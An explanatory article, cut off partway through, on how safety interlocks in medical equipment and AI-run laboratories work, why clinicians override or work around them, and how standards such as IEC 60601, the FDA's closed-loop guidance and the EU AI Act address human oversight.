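# Human override of automated safety interlocks in AI-controlled medical and laboratory systems, and why overrides go wrong

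## What a safety interlock is and what it means to override one

A safety interlock is a hardware or software mechanism that blocks or stops an action until a stated safety condition holds. A laboratory centrifuge will not spin with its lid open, and a radiotherapy machine will not switch on its beam while the treatment-room door is open. An infusion pump, which pushes fluid or medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate, will not start at a dose above the limit the hospital has programmed into it. Computers run most of this equipment, and some of it now uses artificial intelligence (AI) to give advice, raise alarms or adjust the output.

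Designers give most hospital interlocks, and many laboratory ones, a function that lets a person proceed despite an interlock or a warning. An override is a person's use of that function. Designers provide it because the condition an interlock checks only approximates safety. A dose limit that suits nearly every patient will be wrong for a few, a sensor can fail, and a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait for a signature. Overrides let staff treat such patients in time, but they have also let fatal doses through.

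### Blocking and informing

The engineering definition of an interlock comes from factory machinery. *Safety of machinery* (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally for as long as a guard is not closed. A guard fitted with an interlock keeps the machine from starting until the guard is shut, and triggers a stop command if somebody opens it while the machine is running. Some guards also stay locked until the danger has passed, for example when a rotor takes a minute to slow down. Interlocks in hospital software follow the same logic, but the condition is more often a number or a colleague's approval than a closed door.

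An alarm, unlike an interlock, only alerts a person. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for alarms on medical equipment (IEC, 2006) defines an alarm condition as a state in which the alarm system has detected a potential or actual hazardous situation that calls for an operator's awareness or response. If nobody responds, the process continues and the patient remains exposed to the hazard. An interlock that nobody responds to keeps the action blocked, which leaves the patient without the treatment and can be just as dangerous.

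Much equipment both warns staff and prevents an unsafe action. A nurse quoted in *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* recalled a pump that reported a dose mistake and blocked the dose. The same nurse praised monitors that only alert staff to a patient in respiratory distress.

A smart infusion pump checks each entry against a drug library, a table of drugs, concentrations and dose limits. *Get smart, Canada* (Sproul and Newman, 2023), a Canadian survey of these pumps, defines a soft limit in its glossary as one that a practitioner can override and a hard limit as one that nobody can. In practice, a user who reaches a hard limit can either change the entry or run the pump without its library. A soft limit blocks the entry only until somebody presses a key, so for a hurried user it is little more than an alarm with one extra step.

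Some hard limits are physical. *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 paper on medication safety in intensive care, describes a plastic connector whose collar does not fit the standard fitting on other lines, so even a distracted person cannot attach a syringe to the wrong route.

An authorisation gate is an interlock that requires another person's approval, such as a pharmacist's review of an order. How well it works depends less on the software than on whether the approver is available, and at three in the morning they may not be.

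### Override, defeat and workaround

Designers provide for some of the ways people get past interlocks, but not all of them. A defeat disables an interlock in a way its designers did not provide for, such as wedging a door switch. ISO lists screws, needles, pieces of sheet metal, keys, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire as the usual materials. It also counts removing a switch with an ordinary screwdriver and using spare keys that nobody controls. A workaround reaches the blocked result by another route, so the interlock never acts. For example, if someone runs a drug through a smart pump without selecting it from the pump's drug library, the pump has no limit to apply. *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the pump or its library made up about 10% of the errors and policy violations in giving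 infusions.

These terms overlap in the literature. ISO's definition of defeat includes bypassing a device as well as disabling it. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on drug-dispensing cabinets, reports a study whose main example of a workaround by nurses was the cabinet's own override function.

The distinction still matters because the three leave different records. An override usually creates a log entry with a user, a time and sometimes a reason. Taping a switch creates no entry, and a drug run outside the library may look like any other infusion in the log. A hospital that counts only overrides may therefore mistake a rise in workarounds for an improvement.

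Overrides differ less in their motives than in the traces they leave. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), an amendment to an earlier edition of the machinery standard, says that interlocks can be defeated mainly because of shortcomings in the machine's design, and the 2024 edition devotes a clause to reducing the motive to defeat them. *Beyond Human Error* takes the same view of hospital software, where staff may bypass the protected way of programming a pump to keep up with their work if the manual way is faster.

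### One infusion, five layers

In an invented case, a patient on a surgical ward is in pain after an operation and already takes lorazepam, a sedative. A doctor wants to start a morphine infusion at 2 milligrams an hour. Four checks stand between that decision and the morphine entering the patient's vein, and a fifth device monitors the result.

In the prescribing check, the doctor enters the order, and the software compares it with the patient's other medicines and displays a warning that morphine and lorazepam together can suppress breathing. The doctor alone can overrule the warning, typically by picking a reason from a menu or typing one. This can take very little effort. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that prescribers and other users in two Saudi Arabian hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode.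 They typed an entry of their own 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters, such as a single letter.

**The pharmacist's approval.** The order now reaches an authorisation gate. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes one such gate, where software intercepts doubtful orders and returns them to the doctor. A pharmacist then separates true alerts from false ones, and only the orders that the pharmacist approves go on to the nurses' station. A dispensing pharmacist makes a last check. The doctor cannot override this gate by pressing a key and must change the order or persuade the pharmacist, who might in this case propose a lower dose or closer monitoring.

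On many wards, morphine is kept in an automated dispensing cabinet, a set of locked drawers controlled by a computer. Normally a nurse can open the drawer only for an order that a pharmacist has approved. For emergencies, the hospital puts certain drugs on override status, which lets a nurse take them out without that approval. Sources differ on whether an override also bypasses the written order. *Medication overrides pose much higher level of risk* says that staff can remove such a drug for any patient at any time, with neither a written order nor a pharmacist's review. *Optimization of inpatient medication administration among persons with Parkinson's disease* assumes that an order exists and only the review is missing. Skipping the review alone still carries a risk. When staff override the cabinet to get an antipsychotic for an agitated patient with Parkinson's disease, the pharmacist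 loses the chance to recommend a safer alternative.

Suppose a doctor prescribes morphine at 2 milligrams an hour, and the hospital has set the pump's soft limit at 5 and its hard limit at 10. If the nurse selects morphine from the drug library and types 20 by mistake, the pump will not start, and the nurse must correct the entry or leave the library. If the nurse types 6, a second key press confirms the dose. If the nurse types 4, double the prescribed dose, no warning appears, because the limits reflect what is plausible for the drug, not what the doctor ordered for this patient. A data link between the pump and the patient's record closes that gap, but only 9% to 15% of American hospitals had one in 2021, according to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that hospitals often set broad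 limits to reduce alarms, which leaves room for overtreatment within the permitted range.

A bedside monitor measures the oxygen in a patient's blood through a sensor on the finger and sounds an alarm if the level falls. Unless the hospital has linked the monitor to the pump, the pump keeps delivering morphine, so the useful response is for a nurse to go to the bedside and stop it. The nurse can also pause the alarm, which silences it for a limited time, or turn it off, which silences it indefinitely. IEC distinguishes the two states for this reason, and it also advises hospitals to configure alarm systems so that an operator cannot compromise them.

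A different person makes the final decision at each layer, and an override at one layer leaves more errors for the next to catch. A nurse who takes morphine from the cabinet before the pharmacist reviews the order depends on the pump to catch a wrong dose, but the pump cannot detect that the patient is the wrong one.

### Where AI sits in the equipment

AI here mainly means machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from written rules. People who use the equipment often do not make this distinction. The interviews in *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, for example, do not separate AI functions from barcode scanning and ordinary pump safeguards. Such software can occupy four positions, and what it means to overrule it depends on which one it occupies.

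An automated system can give advice, as the prescribing check does. Rule-based advice like this is routine, and machine-learning advice is now in regular clinical use in some fields, such as reading medical images. A user overrules the advice by disregarding it.

An AI system can raise the alarm. ChartWATCH, a machine-learning system developed at the Unity Health hospitals in Toronto, predicts which patients will need intensive care. Mamdani and colleagues report that the project began after a study there found that physicians' predictions of death or intensive care were correct less than a third of the time. ChartWATCH is now in clinical use. Anyone who disagrees with an alert carries on with the existing plan.

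An AI system can control the device itself. A closed-loop controller measures a patient or a process and adjusts its own output without a command for each change. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, lists examples including automatic insulin delivery, ventilators that adjust oxygen to a reading from the patient, and anaesthesia machines that adjust the dose to brain signals. Insulin systems are in everyday use, though most of them calculate doses with conventional control equations rather than machine learning. The guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and invites manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency. In March 2026, Mamdani and colleagues wrote that they knew of no AI algorithm built into a smart infusion pump for hospitals, and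 they called fully automated closed-loop AI a future goal.

A controller acts on its own, so a person overrides it by stopping an action rather than by forcing through one that the machine has withheld, as at the cabinet. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes a hypothetical autonomous insulin pump for intensive care. The pump requires an electronic order, but a nurse with a doctor's spoken instruction can override that requirement. The system then sends the doctor reminders to complete the order. If the pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar, it sounds an alarm and hands control to the nurse.

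Finally, AI can plan the work. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results go back to the software. Most working examples are research installations and prototypes. A person can overrule the planner by rejecting a proposed experiment or halting one in progress, but only if the system leaves enough time to review the experiment.

### Two ways to be wrong

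A person can override a correct stop, as when a nurse leaves the drug library to run morphine at 20 milligrams an hour. A person can also fail to overrule a machine that is wrong. In the York example, the pump has managed patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, many times, but it does not detect that this patient needs tighter control of blood sugar. A clinician who trusts the pump's track record may not notice.

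Some overrides are right, so a count of overrides does not measure error. Researchers therefore look for appropriate overrides, meaning those that reviewers judge clinically or technically right under stated criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of prescribing alerts for both the override rate and the appropriateness of the overrides. Cases where someone should have overridden the system but didn't are harder to count, because the log has no override to record.

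Alarm fatigue contributes to many of these errors. People with alarm fatigue respond to alarms more slowly or less often after exposure to many that needed no action. It grows where alarms have a low positive predictive value, meaning that only a small share of them signal a real hazard.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when there is no alert, instead of checking other evidence. The FDA lists it among the hazards that can appear when automation moves the user from an active role to a passive one.

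Alarm fatigue can lead people to dismiss a correct warning, while automation bias can lead them to accept a wrong output. The same nurse can do both on one shift, silencing a monitor from habit and taking the absence of a pump alarm as proof that the dose is right. Reducing one problem may worsen the other, since removing most of a ward's false alarms also gives staff better reason to trust a machine when it gives no warning. How much they should trust it depends on how common real hazards are and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

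Most recorded cases of either error come from rule-based computers, among them the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. These cases are still relevant to AI-controlled equipment because the operator's situation is much the same. The operator sees a message and can dismiss it with a key, while other patients wait, and remembers how often the message was wrong before. The interlocks around a learned controller may also be ordinary fixed limits. The older cases are a weaker guide to the second error. A pharmacist can read a dose rule and see why it misfired, but a learned model may have no rule to read, and it may make mistakes where nobody thought to check.

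## How interlocks on clinical equipment are designed

Because an interlock's condition only approximates safety, its designers have to choose something the machine can measure or look up as a proxy for the hazard, then set a limit on it. A radiotherapy machine, for example, measures the position of its treatment couch but not that of the tumour. The limit determines how often the interlock stops correct work and how often it lets a mistake through. The devices described here mostly run on fixed rules or conventional control equations, and none of the measurements below comes from a machine-learning system.

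### Smart infusion pumps

To start an infusion, a nurse selects the ward or patient group, then the drug and its concentration, enters the patient's weight if the dose depends on it, and types a rate. The pump's software converts the rate into a dose and compares it with the drug library. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* (Blandford, Furniss and colleagues, 2016) explains that hospitals can set limits for each drug and clinical location, so a dose that passes in intensive care may trigger a warning on a general ward. The nurse can override a soft limit by confirming the dose, but cannot override a hard limit.

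Some pumps also check changes to the infusion rate. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, describe a "single-step rate change" alert, which warns if the jump from the current rate to the new one exceeds a set percentage. It can catch a nurse who types 50 for 5 even where the drug's limits allow 50. Deliberate large changes also trigger it, and staff often make these when adjusting powerful drugs to the patient's response. In records of 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions, rate-change alerts averaged 20.3 per hundred infusions run from the drug library, against 10.6 for soft limits and 2.5 for hard limits. Staff overrode nearly all the alerts that they could override.

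Basic mode, in which the nurse programs the pump without using the library, bypasses all of these checks. Hospitals need it for drugs that are not in the library. About 4% of the infusions that Souza and colleagues studied ran in basic mode.

The pump's log records each alert and what the user did next. Souza and colleagues counted an override if the infusion went ahead unchanged and a "good catch" if the user reprogrammed it. They also counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, and these made up 68% of the total. But a nurse can get past a hard limit by leaving the drug library and running the same dose in basic mode, which the study would still count as a good catch. The pooled records also omitted the drug and the user's reasons. All the authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

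A hospital that builds a library has to decide how tight to make the limits. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, worked through this for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. They multiplied the highest usual dose of each drug by 1.1, which leaves room for rounding. They set no hard limits, because a very sick infant occasionally needs more than the usual maximum. Under this rule, an entry that is *k* times too large triggers a warning only if

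*k* × *d* > 1.1 × *D*

where *d* is the dose the doctor intended and *D* is the highest usual dose. For fentanyl, an opioid, *D* is 2 micrograms per kilogram an hour, which puts the limit at 2.2. If an infant should receive the full 2 micrograms, the pump warns of any error above 10%. If the infant should receive 0.5, the entry has to be more than 4.4 times too large before the pump reacts. For dopamine, a drug that supports blood pressure, the usual range is wider and so is the gap. The limit is 16.5 micrograms per kilogram a minute, and an infant who should receive 2 could get five times as much without a warning.

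The researchers then programmed test pumps with correct and incorrect entries for two imaginary infants. The pumps gave no alerts for the 32 correct entries and alerted for all 32 tenfold errors. They alerted for 73% of twofold, fivefold and tenfold errors combined. When the researchers swapped the rates of two drugs, the pumps alerted for 24% of the errors, because a rate that is wrong for one drug is often normal for another.

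Most errors on real wards seem to be of this plausible kind. Blandford and colleagues cite a survey of the infusions running in one hospital, which found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. The surveyors estimated that smart pumps not linked to other hospital systems would have prevented one of these errors. They judged that pumps linked to electronic prescribing and barcode checks could have prevented more.

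### Dispensing cabinets

A dispensing cabinet's computer checks whether a pharmacist has approved an order for this drug and this patient, rather than comparing the dose with an adjustable limit. The nurse logs in and selects the patient, and the screen lists that patient's approved orders. When the nurse picks one, the computer unlocks only the matching drawer or compartment. This works only if the cabinet is linked to the pharmacy's records. Without that link, any authorised user can take out any stocked drug, so there is no interlock to override.

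To override the interlock, the nurse leaves the patient's list and searches a longer list of drugs that the hospital has approved for override. Some hospitals also require a reason or a second nurse's login for certain drugs. An override skips the pharmacist's review and also makes it easier to pick the wrong drug. The patient's list may contain a dozen drugs, all intended for that patient, whereas the override list may contain many more, some with similar names. Nurses lose the protection of the shorter list when they are most rushed, and patients have died after drugs were retrieved this way.

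The cabinet logs the user, the patient, the drug, the quantity and the time, and marks the removal as an override. Pharmacy staff can later check whether a doctor's order existed. The log cannot show what happened to the drug after it left the drawer, or whether the nurse took the right vial from an open tray of several.

A hospital can adjust the length of the override list and the speed of the pharmacist's review. A short list delays treatment in an emergency if nobody is free to approve the order. If the list is long, staff can treat the review as optional.

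### Radiotherapy couches

Radiotherapy patients usually receive their dose in daily sessions, called fractions, over several weeks, and must lie in the same position each time. A record-and-verify system stores each patient's planned machine settings, compares them with the actual settings before treatment, and records what the machine delivered. These settings include the couch position.

In *Analysis of couch position tolerance limits to detect mistakes in patient setup*, Hadley, Balter and Lam (2009) studied couch position limits at the University of Michigan. An unexpected couch position can reveal that therapists have lined the patient up with the wrong skin mark, forgotten a planned shift or opened the wrong patient's plan. Couch position is a good indicator of the patient's position only if something holds the patient to the couch, such as a mask that attaches at the same point on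 the table every day.

The software compares the couch's actual and planned positions along each of three axes and interrupts the treatment if any difference exceeds the tolerance. At Michigan, therapists then recheck the essential parts of the set-up and may take another X-ray. If they find no mistake, they can override the interlock, typically by confirming under a personal login. The treatment history records the couch position used that day, but not whether the patient was lying correctly.

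Nobody knows a patient's ideal couch position in advance. The simplest solution is to use the first day's position as the plan, but that position may be unusual. This happened with one breast patient, and the couch's height was then out of tolerance on every day except one. Therapists treating such a patient would have to override the interlock almost daily, even though nothing was wrong.

Hadley and colleagues proposed averaging instead. Suppose the daily position varies around the patient's true average with a standard deviation of σ. A comparison between today and the first day contains two such variations, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. They set the tolerance at twice that figure, or about 2.8σ. If the plan is the running average of all earlier days, the tolerance on day *n* becomes

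2σ × √(*n* / (*n* − 1))

which shrinks towards 2σ as the course goes on. Either way, about one day in twenty falls outside the tolerance by chance on any one axis.

In a simulation of a million patients with 35 fractions each, averaging raised the share of outlying positions that the interlock detected from 32% to 72%, with no increase in warnings. The gain was smaller in real treatment records, and detection got worse for patients having whole-brain treatment. Positions counted as outlying if they were far from the patient's own average, so the percentages measure detection of unusual positions, some of which were harmless.

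The tolerances depend heavily on how still the patient is held. With the first-day method, the sideways tolerance was 1.2 centimetres for head and neck patients, who wore fixed masks, and 5.6 centimetres for prostate patients, who had no fixing device. The prostate tolerance along the length of the couch reached 8.7 centimetres. Even with limits this loose, at least one axis triggered a warning in 12% to 20% of fractions, because each of the three axes was checked separately and could raise a false alarm.

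### Insulin controllers

In automated insulin delivery, an algorithm reads a glucose sensor under the skin and recalculates the insulin pump's dose every few minutes. No one confirms each dose, so the interlocks have to be built into this control loop.

Some interlocks control whether automatic mode may start or continue. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices have entrance criteria, so that the algorithm has enough information about the patient before treatment begins. In an insulin system, these would include a working sensor and a record of recent insulin doses. The software then has to keep checking the sensor for missing readings, noise, gradual drift and jumps that the body could not produce. It may prompt the user for a finger-prick test to check a doubtful reading.

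Other interlocks cap the dose. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider limits on the amount delivered, how quickly delivery can change, and the total over time, including the part that "the body has not yet responded to". This last limit is vital for insulin, which keeps working for hours. A controller that used only the current glucose reading would keep adding insulin before earlier doses had taken effect, and the patient's blood sugar could later fall dangerously low.

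If the controller detects a fault, it enters a fallback mode. When a sensor disconnects, for example, the device can keep delivering the drug at a preset rate and notify the user, who may be asleep. The FDA asks manufacturers to allow for the user's reaction time and to ensure that the fallback mode never interferes with someone taking over. The display should give the reason for the change, the amount of drug already delivered and how to fix the problem. Before automatic mode resumes, the user should enter any treatment given by hand. Otherwise, the controller's running total would be too low and its cap would allow too much of the drug.

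The user can override the controller by pausing insulin delivery, switching to manual mode or giving an extra dose. A user who wants more insulin than the automatic mode will deliver can also easily work around the controller by overstating the carbohydrates in a meal, because the controller cannot verify that figure.

The recommended log records much more than a cabinet's does. It covers the system's variables, every mode change, how many times a clinician intervened and every entry at the user interface. An investigator could use it to reconstruct what the controller did and what the clinician saw before intervening.

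### Keeping the check separate from the controller

A safety channel consists of a sensor, some logic and a means of stopping the output, which together carry out a check. It protects the patient only if it still works when the controller fails, so the channel and the controller should have as little in common as possible.

If a controller and its safety channel each develop a dangerous fault on one day in a thousand, and the faults are independent, both occur together on one day in a million. If a tenth of the faults have a cause that disables both parts at once, they coincide on about one day in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Making either part more reliable helps little while the shared cause remains.

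A controller and its interlock can fail together, most obviously when they share a sensor. Suppose a glucose sensor reads 14 millimoles per litre, which is high, when the true value is a normal 5. The controller increases the insulin. A low-glucose cut-off that uses the same sensor also receives the reading of 14, so it stays inactive while the patient's blood sugar falls. A cap on total insulin still works, because it does not use the glucose reading. But if the cap is part of the controller's own program, a software fault that resets the running total to zero can let the pump exceed it. A separate processor that can stop the pump motor would still work after that fault, provided its designers did not copy the faulty calculation into it.

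Shared data can cause the same harm even when no component fails. In the Helsinki unit, the electronic record uses the infant's weight to calculate the infusion rate, and the pump uses it to calculate its limit. By Kuitunen and colleagues' figures, the fentanyl limit at one standard concentration is 0.44 millilitres an hour for a 1-kilogram infant and 1.54 for a 3.5-kilogram infant. If staff enter the heavier weight for the lighter infant in both places, the record can calculate a rate of 1.4 millilitres an hour, three and a half times the lighter infant's highest usual dose, and the pump will accept it.

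A controller can also prevent an alarm from sounding by working as intended. The FDA warns that a closed-loop device may hold a vital sign steady while the patient's underlying condition deteriorates. For instance, a ventilator that automatically supplies more oxygen can keep a patient's oxygen reading normal as the lungs get worse. The monitor's low-oxygen alarm never sounds, whereas on a manual ventilator the falling reading would have brought a nurse to the bedside. Although the alarm has its own electronics, it relies on the same reading that the controller is correcting. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display how much treatment it is delivering, with alarms where necessary, so that staff can detect the deterioration from the rising oxygen supply.

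A nurse who checks a controller by reading its screen also depends on the controller's sensor and software. To find out whether an override is right, the nurse needs independent evidence, such as a finger-prick test, a blood sample or a look at the patient.

The FDA mentions backup sensors and supervisory layers of software as possible safety features, but it does not ask for an independent channel in every closed-loop device. It also notes that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may not be accurate enough to drive treatment. A clinician can discount an odd reading on a monitor, but a controller will act on it.

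### What standards and the law require

Under the alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, manufacturers rank each alarm condition by how serious the harm could be if nobody responded and how soon it would begin. A condition that could kill within moments gets high priority, while one that could cause only slow, minor harm may need only a low-priority signal. According to the FDA, the 2020 edition treats any alert intended to control a risk as an alarm condition, which manufacturers should evaluate as part of the alarm system. On that reading, they should evaluate a pump's soft-limit warning as carefully as a monitor's alarm.

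A companion standard for closed-loop controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, covers fallback modes, data logging, the controller's speed and stability of response, and the analysis of disturbances such as a second drug or a change in the patient's position. The FDA bases its guidance on this standard and recommends testing the device under the worst reasonably foreseeable conditions and checking that users can do what a fallback mode requires of them. The guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law.

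Under ISO 14119, the machinery standard on interlocks, designers should first consider why workers would defeat an interlock. They should identify the tasks it makes slow or impossible, such as cleaning or clearing a jam, and provide a safe way to do them, such as a special mode with reduced speed. If a motive remains, they should make defeat physically harder, for instance by placing a switch out of reach, using fixings that ordinary tools cannot undo, or fitting a coded switch that a piece of metal will not trigger. The standard does not govern hospital software, but the same order of steps would suit a pump whose basic mode is quicker to use than its library. Designers would first try to make the library quicker to use.

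Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. A ventilator's safe state can hardly be off, so its manufacturer would need something like a fallback mode. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It has no matching provision on the opposite error, overriding a correct stop.

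These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices. The original date for these products was 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The date is 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

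Even in 2028, Article 14 may not apply in full. The European Commission can now limit specific duties, including those on human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. For now, medical devices stay under both the AI Act and the device regulations, as MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* points out. The Commission has also proposed making the device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

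The same regulation redefines a "safety component" as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned model that decided whether to block a dose would fit that definition. An ordinary drug library probably falls outside the Act, because people write its limits and the software infers nothing.

### Trade-offs the standards leave open

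In *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (2020), Strigini and Gadala reviewed the IEC's usability and alarm standards for medical devices. They thought it plausible that the standards had made patients safer, but complained that the standards give firm instructions on easy matters, such as the colour of a display or the pitch of an alarm, and only vague warnings on hard ones.

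Strigini and Gadala's main example is the alarm standard's instruction to minimise both false alarms and missed hazards. For a given sensor and algorithm, a designer can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. A more sensitive alarm can also lead users to miss more hazards if they learn to ignore it. According to the usability guidance, a user may let a battery run down because the warning symbol was not noticeable enough. Strigini and Gadala reply that the user may have noticed the symbol but learned from experience to disregard it, in which case a brighter one could make matters worse. Telling users how often a device is wrong can also backfire, since some people then disagree with it at roughly that rate instead of judging each case.

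Later documents partly address this. A draft amendment to the alarm standard added the terms "alarm fatigue", "alarm flood" and "nuisance alarm signal". Strigini and Gadala welcomed the terms but asked for accompanying examples and remedies. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA lists complacency, loss of situational awareness and the decay of clinical skills as hazards of closed-loop devices. It also accepts that some errors will emerge only in realistic use, and it recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults and fallback modes. This partly answers the objection that a single test with first-time users cannot reveal over-reliance, though a short study may still end before users grow complacent.

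The criticism about trade-offs still holds. The FDA refers manufacturers back to the IEC standard for recommendations on alarms, and it lists kinds of dose limit to consider but gives no method for weighing false stops against missed errors. Article 14 addresses automation bias largely by asking that overseers be aware of it. Strigini and Gadala had already found the same weakness in an American aviation standard, which concentrated on training users to recognise the bias although designers could have changed the device.

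The standards can fairly be defended on the grounds that, as Strigini and Gadala concede, researchers disagree about many of the remedies, and documents already over a hundred pages long cannot keep growing. The right balance between false stops and missed errors also varies from place to place. Hadley and colleagues describe the couch tolerance as a policy question for each department to discuss with its physicians and administrators, because a limit that suits a patient in a fixed mask would constantly stop treatment for a patient without one. But a standard could require a manufacturer or hospital to state how many false stops it expects from a limit and how many errors it expects the limit to miss. Hadley and colleagues produced estimates of that kind from treatment records their department already held.

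The other gap concerns deliberate acts. The IEC usability standards exclude "abnormal use" from the risks a manufacturer must assess, and define it partly as a conscious decision to act against normal use. Strigini and Gadala describe a clinician who widens a monitor's alarm limits because constant false alarms are distracting. This may endanger the patient, and the manufacturer's false-alarm rate provoked it, but a designer could read the definition as excluding it because the choice is conscious. The FDA is stricter and asks for an analysis of reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO's machinery standard goes further and calls for designers to find the motive for the act and remove it.

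## How interlocks for AI-run laboratories are designed and tested

An infusion pump checks one entry typed by a nurse. In a self-driving laboratory, the commands come from software, increasingly a large language model, and one experiment can send dozens of them to several instruments. King (2026) warns in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that AI systems doing science could connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. The interlocks described here, nearly all published in 2026, are mostly conventional checks placed around a learned planner, and they have been tested only on a small scale.

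### From planner to instrument

A command passes through four links. The planner, an AI model, chooses an experiment and writes out its steps. Orchestration software turns the steps into a schedule and keeps track of what is on the bench. A driver, a small program written for one instrument, translates each command into signals the instrument can use. The instrument then heats, pumps or moves.

Designers can put a check at any of these links. At the top, a person can read the plan, or the model can review its own work, as it does in AutoLabs, a system at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the system passes each finished protocol back to the language model with a checklist, sometimes several times. This is inexpensive, but the model misses the same kinds of errors when reviewing as when planning.

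The orchestration software can simulate the whole plan against the current contents of the bench. Below it, an instrument's driver can reject unknown commands and out-of-range values. On the instrument itself, a thermal cut-out or pressure-relief valve works without any information about the experiment. The lower checks take less of the experiment into account, but they also depend less on the software above them being correct.

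### Limits, filters and transactions in Safe-SDL

A command can be valid code and still be dangerous to carry out. Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026) call this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" in *Safe-SDL* and propose a framework to contain it. A "safety kernel" in the orchestration software checks whether a plan is allowed to run, and a separate filter on dedicated hardware monitors the instruments while the plan runs.

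The framework starts from a permitted operating domain, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. The laboratory describes its state, *x*, as a list of temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of material and steps completed. Each limit is a function *c*ᵢ(*x*) that must not rise above zero. For a reactor with a maximum of 120 °C, for example, the function is the temperature minus 120. The domain consists of all the states that satisfy every limit at once:

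*C* = {*x* : *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 for every *i*}

Limits can also cover chemicals that must not come into contact, zones that a robot arm must not enter and steps that must happen in a certain order.

A process can be inside its limits and still be heading out of them too fast to stop. The hardware filter deals with this through control barrier functions. Such a function, *h*(*x*), measures the margin left before a limit, and the filter requires that the margin never shrink faster than a set proportion of itself:

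d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

If the margin starts at *h*₀, it can never fall below *h*₀e^(−γ*t*), which stays above zero. (The paper allows a more general function in place of γ*h*.) Suppose a vessel must stay under 80 °C, the heater directly sets how fast it warms, and γ is 0.1 per minute. The margin is 80 minus the temperature, so the vessel may warm by at most 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, 0.5 °C a minute at 75 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. The same rule applies to movement. If a robot arm is 20 centimetres outside its required clearance from some glassware and γ is 0.5 per second, the arm may approach at no more than 10 centimetres a second.

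The filter replaces the planner's command, *u*_AI, with the closest command that satisfies the rule, by minimising ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖² subject to the barrier conditions. When the vessel is at 60 °C, for example, the filter reduces a requested warming rate of 5 °C a minute to 2 °C a minute. Safe commands pass through unchanged.

This guarantee holds only if the controls can actually hold the process back. Some reactions release heat faster than any cooling system can remove it, and once such a reaction is under way the filter has no safe command to choose. The kernel therefore has to stop it beforehand, which is the purpose of a procedure called CRUTD, modelled on database transactions:

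1. Create: the planner submits a request, which the system logs with the reasoning behind it.
2. Read: the system reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo: a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real laboratory, runs the request from start to finish.
4. Test: the kernel compares every stage of the simulation with the limits, not only the end state.
5. Do: the hardware carries out the commands and aborts if the readings depart from the prediction.

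A final step confirms that the result matches the target, then releases the equipment. If a test or run fails, the system aborts and rolls back what it can.

The paper illustrates this with a planner that submits a plan to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike of 300 °C, the kernel rejects the plan, and the planner submits a new version that adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call this a documented intervention but do not identify the reaction, so the example is more useful as an explanation of the procedure than as evidence that the procedure works. They report no test results of their own. They define useful measures, such as the share of safe operations that the system wrongly blocks, but give no values for them.

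### Reviewed drivers in PUDA

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system already running in several materials laboratories. Its main safety boundary is at the driver. AI agents compose protocols, but only reviewed driver code operates the hardware. An agent picks a command from a catalogue and fills in the parameters. Before the command is sent, the software checks that it exists, that the required inputs are present, and that each value has the right type and falls within the allowed range.

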